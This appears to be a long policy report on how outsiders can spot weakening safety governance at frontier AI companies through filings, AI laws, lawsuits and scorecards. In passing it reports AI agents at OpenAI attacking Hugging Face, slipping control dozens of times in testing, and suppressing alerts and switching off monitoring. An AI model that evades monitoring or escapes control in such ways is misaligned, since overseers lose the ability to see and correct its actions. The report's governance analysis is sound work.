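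Signs that share a cause still count as separate evidence if that cause is the hollowing out itself. For example, a chief executive who wants to silence the safety staff may cut their budget, ignore their objections and replace their leader. The signs are less reliable if they share a cause that could also produce them at a sound company, such as a rival's job offers, fast growth or a merger.

Before adding up signs, an observer should ask whether one ordinary event could explain them all. In May 2024, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, and the company disbanded their Superalignment team. These events were closely connected and should count as little more than one sign. The report that OpenAI had refused the team's requests for chips adds more evidence, because the refusals came before the departures and so could not have resulted from them.

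Signs from different parts of the structure are usually more independent than signs from the same part. For example, a vacant trustee's seat and a weakened clause in a safety policy are probably less closely related than two resignations from the same team.

### Goodhart's law

A sign can also stop predicting failure because people start watching it. This is known as Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern summarized as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who had observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them to control the economy.

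Suppose 90% of sound companies have a board safety committee and 40% of hollowed-out ones do. A committee is then a fairly good sign that a company is sound. If large investors begin to demand one, almost every company will set one up, and the figures might become 99% and 97%. The committees at the sound companies are as useful as before, but an outsider can no longer use them to tell the two groups apart.

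Governance ratings went wrong in the same way. ISS rated companies and also sold them advice on how to improve their scores. Sonnenfeld complained that a company had to become a client to find out what ISS disliked about its pay plan. Companies got extra credit if their directors took ISS's courses, according to Kellogg Insight. ISS's owner, RiskMetrics, dropped the single score in February 2010 and stopped giving credit for the courses. Scorecards of AI companies could have the same problem if they reward anything a company can quickly publish.

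A sign of sound governance stays reliable even when companies try to fake it if it costs a hollowed-out company much more to produce than it costs a sound one. When tests find a serious danger, a sound company delays the launch whether or not outsiders are watching, so it loses nothing extra by making the delay public. A hollowed-out company would have to give up months of revenue to show the same delay.

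| Easy to supply for show | Harder to fake |
|---|---|
| A safety expert on the board | The expert's right to see every test result and to disagree in public |
| A safety committee | A dated list of the launches it delayed, and for how long |
| A safety report on launch day | Outside testers who choose what to test and have enough time to do it |
| A policy that encourages staff to speak up | Staff who objected and still have the same jobs a year later |
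| A promise to put safety first | A commitment that a regulator or court can enforce |

Each of these can be faked. A company can present a commercial delay as caution, or keep one well-known critic on the staff while quietly moving others. But faking several of these for years would take a lot of money, which a very rich company could afford, and the cooperation of many people, any of whom might talk.

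### From thousands of companies to five

The large studies cover thousands of listed companies and the crimes or accounting errors that regulators, courts and auditors recorded. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and nobody keeps a comparable record of which ones had safety committees that had lost the power to refuse anything.

There are so few companies that outsiders will learn very little from experience about which signs work. Suppose one of five AI companies is being hollowed out, and a sign appears at 60% of hollowed-out companies and 20% of sound ones. The chance that the sign appears only at the hollowed-out company is about 25%. The chance that it is absent there but appears at one or more of the sound companies is about 24%. Outsiders could easily mistake a good sign for a worthless one, or the reverse, for many years.

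Fraud also differs from weak safety governance in that people who commit fraud know they are doing wrong and try to hide it. A company can weaken its safety governance openly and in good faith, as Anthropic arguably did when it dropped its commitment to pause and published its reasons. Comparing public documents may therefore reveal more about an AI company than it would have about Enron. But AI researchers criticise their employers in public far more than most bank employees do, so a complaint from one of them is weaker evidence that something is wrong.

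Evidence from refineries is closer in one respect, because it concerns physical danger and pressure to keep production going. The odd messages and the server crash at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face did little harm, like the vapour releases at Texas City before the one that caused a disaster. But this is one case, chosen after the fact. Chemical engineers also know fairly well which small leaks can lead to an explosion, while AI companies are still learning which odd behaviour in a model matters. Refinery managers can compare this year's leaks with last year's because they run the same equipment for decades, whereas an AI company may replace its main model within months.

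The reasons some signs did better than others probably carry over, since they don't depend on the industry. Accounts predicted trouble better than board structure because they record more of what a company does, and employees reveal fraud because they see it happen.

Comparing a company with its own past would partly make up for the small number of companies to study. One suitable measure is the time a safety committee has between receiving the full test results and the launch. If the median fell from 20 days over ten launches to four days over the next ten, the change would be unlikely to be due to chance.

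## What outsiders can see at each AI company

Outsiders need a public record to compare a company with its own past, and the five leading AI companies leave very different ones. Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and, since November, Anthropic are publicly traded, so they must report certain events to investors. OpenAI is still private, but the charity that controls it must make its tax return public. Newer AI laws also cover companies of this size, but much of the information companies disclose under them goes only to officials.

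### Securities filings

A listed American company must file a Form 8-K, a short public notice, within four business days of certain events, including the departure of a director or top executive (Item 5.02). If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows about the disagreement, the company must describe it. The company must also show the director what it has filed and publish any letter the director sends in reply. For other resignations, it only has to report the resignation and its date.

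Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board in May, while the company was still private, and outsiders still don't know why. Item 5.02 now applies to Anthropic. If another director left and the Item 5.02 notice mentioned no disagreement, that would be mild evidence that there was none. Hiding a disagreement could expose the company to a claim that it misled investors, but an unhappy director may never mention the disagreement to anyone.

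Item 5.02 doesn't cover the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are not directors. It doesn't cover a head of safety unless that person is one of the company's top executives.

The annual proxy statement, which a listed company sends to shareholders before their yearly meeting, is slower but more detailed. It names the directors whom the board considers independent, describes how the board oversees risk, and lists dealings worth more than $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. Anthropic must publish this information for 2026 by the end of April 2027, in a proxy statement or its annual report. A deal signed in January may not appear until April of the next year, almost 16 months later. OpenAI has no such duty, and the public learned of its directors' shares in Cerebras from a lawsuit.

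Another part of Form 8-K was added in the reforms after Enron's collapse. A listed company that exempts its chief executive or finance chief from its code of ethics must disclose this within four business days, on the form or on its website. The waivers Enron gave its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, would now require such a notice. No similar rule applies when an AI company makes an exception to its safety policy, because a safety policy is not a code of ethics.

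A company that wants to list must also publish a prospectus, though it can keep the drafts confidential until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that OpenAI had filed confidentially by June. Regulators may therefore have been reading about its share classes and directors' interests for six months, while the public has not seen the draft. Anthropic's prospectus was public for 24 days before its shares began trading.

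The most precise information in securities filings is financial. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) cites Anthropic's operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. No rule requires Anthropic to disclose how much it spent on safety.

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX file the same forms, but those forms cover the whole parent company. Alphabet has to disclose within days that a director has left its board, but not that the person who judges whether Google DeepMind's models are dangerous has left.

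Lévesque argues that the legal differences between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic matter less than they seem, because all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market". That claim is too sweeping, since OpenAI held back a large training run in August at considerable cost. But the argument is a good reason not to treat a detailed filing about a company's structure as evidence of how the company behaves.

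### Charters and tax returns

Volunteers have ordered Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware, and loops described the latest version within a few weeks of its amendment. But a charter can refer to documents that outsiders can't order. Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required certain decisions, listed in a private agreement, to be approved by either 61% of the directors or a particular director elected by investors.

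American charities must make public an annual tax return, Form 990. According to the New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation's latest return values its interest in the business at about $167 billion. The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million that year. The Times published these figures on 1 December 2026, eleven months after the end of the year they cover.

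The form also has a few questions about governance. A charity must report how many hours a week each director works for it, whether it made significant changes to its governing documents, whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, and whether it kept minutes for every committee that can act on the board's behalf. For OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, outsiders can learn from this whether minutes exist, but not what they contain.

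Public filings help outsiders only if someone reads them. OpenAI's previous return left out the word "safely", but the omission attracted wide attention only about three months after the filing, when Gioino (2026) covered it for Fortune.

Anthropic's trust is harder to follow than OpenAI's Foundation because it is not a charity that files a Form 990, and loops notes that it doesn't have to make any public filings about its agreement. Outsiders can read the version of the agreement that Anthropic attached to its listing documents, but they depend on the company's filings to learn of any changes.

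### Laws on AI in California, New York and Europe

AI laws in California, New York and the European Union set different rules for what the public sees and what officials see. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying rules.

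| Rules | What the public sees | What goes to officials | Time limit for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company's safety framework, any material change with a reason, and a report on each new frontier model | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | A safety framework and reports on new models, much as in California | Incident reports | 72 hours |
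| EU code of practice | Summaries, where these help to reduce the risk | The full framework, a report on each model, and incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53 helps most with changes to safety policies. A large developer must publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification. The law doesn't require the justification to be good, but it does bar a company from rewriting its framework without disclosing the change.

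SB 53 is weaker on incident reporting. As enacted, it mostly covers events that kill or injure someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began during a test, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the law did not require a report. The odd messages in May were even less likely to require one.

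The state keeps individual incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. If five companies file most of the reports, the public can learn very little about any of them from a total of 12 incidents.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger. Large developers must let them report anonymously inside the company, update them every month, and pass their reports to directors at least once a quarter. This could help directors learn about problems that managers keep from them. But a company that releases a model every few weeks could release several before its directors see a report, and outsiders will again see only yearly summaries.

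The European code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it can choose how to show that it does, which makes its reports harder to compare with the others'.

### Lawsuits and investigations

Court cases can reveal facts that companies aren't required to publish. Elon Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in federal court in August 2024. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, his lawyers obtained records that OpenAI would never have released by choice. OpenAI's directors had to answer questions under oath in May 2026, 21 months after he sued.

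That is how outsiders learned about the committee's two requests for delay and about the holdings in Cerebras. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that the case also showed Altman had stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. The largest stake, worth about $1.7 billion, was in Helion, a fusion company that was negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public.

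Discovery is also haphazard. Musk owns a competitor and sued over OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so his lawyers had a reason to ask who controlled the company's safety decisions. A copyright case of the same size might have revealed nothing about the committee. Many cases also settle before anyone testifies.

Shareholders in a Delaware company can also demand internal records if they have credible grounds to suspect wrongdoing. Boeing's shareholders used this right to obtain their 600,000 pages. Delaware narrowed the right in 2025, and shareholders now mostly get formal records such as minutes, board papers and directors' questionnaires about their independence. These would still show what a safety committee received before a launch, and when. Anyone who owns Anthropic's shares can now try to use this right.

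Governments can demand much more information than shareholders can, but companies may not provide it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company.

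OpenAI disputes this account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said that the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company had worked constructively with California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office. OpenAI had also published detailed reports on the hack. In October it voluntarily disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

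A complaint gives only one side's account, and "lost control" could cover anything from a serious break-in to an agent that opened the wrong website. The number is still informative because, until the lawsuit, the public had heard about only a handful of incidents and had no way to know there were dozens more.

The lawsuit also shows how much a well-informed outsider's view can change. Bonta, who had more access to OpenAI than any journalist or advocacy group, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions that would make safety a priority there. Just over a year later, he was suing both the business and the Foundation that is supposed to oversee it.

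### Leaks and public resignations

Leaks can be much faster than any of these channels, but nobody can rely on them. Employees' doubts about unreleased models reached Axios in November while the companies were still debating what to do. But the test of GPT-4 in India took about a year and a half to become public.

Outsiders know far more about disputes at OpenAI than about those at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, because OpenAI has had a public boardroom crisis, a long trial and many former employees who talk to journalists. A longer list of warning signs at OpenAI may partly reflect how closely people watch it. Before concluding that a quieter company is safer, an observer should ask whether its staff could speak and whether any reporter was asking them to.

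### An audit of OpenAI's commitments

In September 2026, the Not For Private Gain coalition judged whether OpenAI was keeping each of the 20 commitments in its restructuring agreements. The coalition could use only public information, so its results are a good measure of how much an outsider can find out.

| Verdict | Number of commitments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation can still appoint and remove the business's directors |
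| Presumed compliant | 8 | Leaders of the Foundation and the business meet the attorney general's office regularly |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The business gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | The business has three committees made up only of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | The business publishes a yearly report on its mission |

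The coalition could therefore confirm five commitments, a quarter of the total. Four were easy to check because they concern OpenAI's headquarters, its share rights, the wording of its mission and a document on its website. The fifth was the committee's power to halt a release, which the coalition could confirm only because Kolter had testified in Musk's lawsuit four months earlier. Without the lawsuit, the coalition would probably have had to rely on a presumption, as it did for eight other commitments.

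"Presumed compliant" mostly means that nobody has seen a breach, which is weak evidence when nobody outside could have seen one. For example, directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties, but the coalition notes that it wouldn't expect public confirmation that they had. The lack of a visible breach is stronger evidence that the company has kept its promise to get the Foundation's written approval before creating a new class of shares that can elect directors, because such a class would appear in the charter.

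The three negative verdicts involve judgment, and the coalition has been critical of the restructuring from the start. It lists the independence of the business's directors as potentially noncompliant, although it accepts that they meet a narrow definition of independence because Altman is the only director who works there. A more sympathetic reader could call that compliant. The coalition also doubts that OpenAI's directors consider only the mission when they decide on safety, as the charter requires. It bases this doubt on incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but a company can have a serious accident even if its directors have the right priorities.

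OpenAI hasn't explained which decisions count as safety decisions, but Not For Private Gain noted in an earlier assessment that the attorneys general included "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members among them. The committee can therefore bring a matter under the safety rules by acting on it, but this doesn't help with matters that management never brings to the committee.

Since the audit, OpenAI has appointed Paul Christiano only to the Foundation's board. That confirms one of the two commitments that were undecided, bringing the number confirmed to six. The other, the mission report, is still undecided.

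### The missing mission report

OpenAI's business agreed to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the first report appears to have been due by late October 2026. In early December there was still no sign of it.

A delay of a few weeks doesn't prove much. OpenAI might read "annually" as once per calendar year, or it might be waiting for advice on how the report would affect its stock market listing or the California lawsuit. But this was one of the few commitments that anyone could check on their own. If the report hasn't appeared by the end of the year, it will be hard to argue that OpenAI has kept the agreement under any reading.

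The coalition wants the report to cover eight subjects. Several would fill gaps in the audit, such as what the committee did about earlier security incidents, what staff it has, and whether it will keep its powers after a stock market listing. The coalition also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Another subject is an old promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise is still on OpenAI's website, but the company has rarely said what it would do to keep it.

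Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but doesn't require it to make the report public. Anthropic has published its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) and says it will publish one every year. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect people to take the company's progress on faith.

The five main chapters of Anthropic's report cover results in the wider world, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits. None covers how the company makes its own decisions. The most useful part for an observer of governance is therefore the closing commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, where the trustees can say each year what worries them. If their comments become blander while the models become more dangerous, or if the commentary disappears, that would be a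 warning sign anyone could see on the day of publication.

### Scorecards and outside assessors

Several groups grade AI companies so that readers don't have to follow all these documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, asks experts to grade companies from A to F for its AI Safety Index. The experts use public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D.

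The index is useful for checking whether a document exists. In the July 2025 edition, the institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The following year, three researchers lost their jobs at OpenAI in a dispute over what they had shared. Readers could not have predicted from the policy's existence how the company would treat the researchers.

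Questionnaire answers can add facts that aren't public elsewhere, but the institute can't enter a company to check them. If a company doesn't answer, the panel has less information, so a low grade may partly reflect silence rather than worse practice. It is fair to mark a company down for silence when judging whether it is accountable to outsiders, but silence is much more ambiguous evidence of whether its safety committee works.

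The December 2025 study of safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues has the narrower aim of judging the policies' text against detailed criteria. Others can read the same text and check the scores, so it is the easiest of these assessments to verify. It can't show whether a company follows its policy.

Both assessments put Anthropic first or joint first among the five companies, as did the Foundation Model Transparency Index that month. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than three independent results would be, because they rely on many of the same published documents. *OpenAI Report Card* instead grades OpenAI against promises the company made to a state. But it covers only OpenAI, so readers can't use it to compare companies, and its organisers had already written to Bonta about OpenAI's board in May.

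Assessors who work inside a company can check much more. OpenAI announced a trial of this approach in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on the same day that California sued. Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and monitoring systems. OpenAI's rules for the trial cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is also willing to have embedded evaluators.

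These assessors will mostly study technology, but a company can have excellent monitoring and a committee that never sees the results. With little extra work, they could also ask when the committee received a report, whether it was the full version, and what happened next. Their findings would be more convincing than a scorecard's if the company could not choose which findings to publish.

### Where each sign shows

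The table below gives estimates of what the public could see if each of the main signs from earlier sections appeared at each company in December 2026. "Visible" means a dependable public record would show the sign. "Partly" means outsiders would see some cases or some of the facts. "Invisible" means they would probably learn about it only through a leak or a lawsuit. For Google DeepMind and xAI, entries about directors, charters and private agreements refer to Alphabet and SpaceX.

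| Sign | Where it shows | Likely delay | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A director leaves | Form 8-K; OpenAI's own announcements | Four business days if listed | Partly | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| A trustee leaves | Company announcements | Weeks to months | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| A director gains business ties to the company | Proxy statement, prospectus | Up to 16 months | Partly | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
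| The body that reviews releases gets a narrower mandate | Safety policies, public agreements | Weeks to months | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| That body loses staff, time or early access to test results | No public record | Unknown | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
| That body stops delaying releases | Court testimony | Years | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
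| The company breaks up a safety team | News reports, staff posts | Days to months | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Safety researchers get less computing power | Leaks | Months to years | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Management overrules a safety objection | Leaks, court records | Months to years | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
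| Safety staff resign or lose their jobs | News reports, staff posts | Days to weeks | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Departing staff sign agreements not to criticise | Leaks | Years | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
| A safety report is late or missing | Launch and publication dates | None | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| A safety report leaves out bad news | Marked redactions, outside reviews | Weeks to months | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
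| The charter or bylaws change | Form 8-K, state records | Four business days if listed; otherwise until someone orders a copy | Partly | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| A private agreement about control changes | Exhibits to securities filings | Up to several months | Invisible | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The safety policy becomes weaker | Old and new versions | Up to 30 days | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
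| The company makes an exception to its safety policy | Risk reports, company statements | Up to six months | Partly | Partly | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |

Some of these entries are matters of judgment. For example, OpenAI's charter is public but its bylaws are not, so changes to the two documents get a "partly". Exceptions to its safety policy also get a "partly", because OpenAI has promised to acknowledge only some of them, such as those it makes in response to a competitor. Someone who treated a single leak as enough would move several entries from "invisible" to "partly".

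Of the 81 entries that apply, 22 are visible, 30 are partly visible and 29 are invisible. OpenAI has two visible entries, compared with five at each of the other companies. A stock market listing would make three more of OpenAI's entries visible: those on departing directors, their business ties, and changes to the charter and bylaws.

Public filings don't necessarily give outsiders a better view of safety governance at Meta or xAI than they have at OpenAI. Investors will learn promptly if a director leaves SpaceX, but Musk can replace that director regardless. Alphabet's directors oversee a huge company in which AI releases are one subject among many. The filings at SpaceX and Alphabet cover boards that have little practical part in deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

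Across the rows, nearly all the signs outsiders can see concern formal power, such as who sits on the board, what the charter permits and what the policy requires. The signs they can't see at any company concern effective power, including whether reviewers have enough time, whether they ever delay anything and what happens when someone objects. A company could therefore hollow out its safety governance for years while every public record stayed in order.

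### The disclosures that would help most

Four yearly disclosures would make 25 of the 29 invisible entries visible.

| What the company would publish every year | Invisible entries it would make visible |
|---|---|
| For the body that reviews releases: each delay it asked for and how long it lasted, its staff, its meeting hours, and the days between the full test results and each launch | 10 |
| The number of written objections from safety staff, how many management overruled, and how many of the objectors still had the same job a year later | 5 |
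| The computing power that safety researchers asked for and the amount they received, as shares of the company's total for research and training | 5 |
| The standard agreements that departing employees sign | 5 |

At Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, management, rather than a board committee, reviews releases. These companies could publish the same figures for whichever internal group does the reviews. Small numbers might identify people, so a company with only two objections in a year could give a range or combine the figures for two years.

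A company could also manipulate the figures. Embedded assessors could check for this by choosing several launches at random and comparing the published record with the committee's papers. They could also interview the people who ran the tests, without their managers present.

OpenAI could include all four disclosures in its overdue mission report, and Anthropic could add them to its next *Public Benefit Report*. California could extend SB 53 to require them from every large developer. Companies would then not have to worry about looking worse than their rivals for being more honest.

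The company should disclose the committee's record first. That record covers the most entries that outsiders can't see, and the company already has the information because it scheduled the meetings, sent out the test results and set the launch dates.
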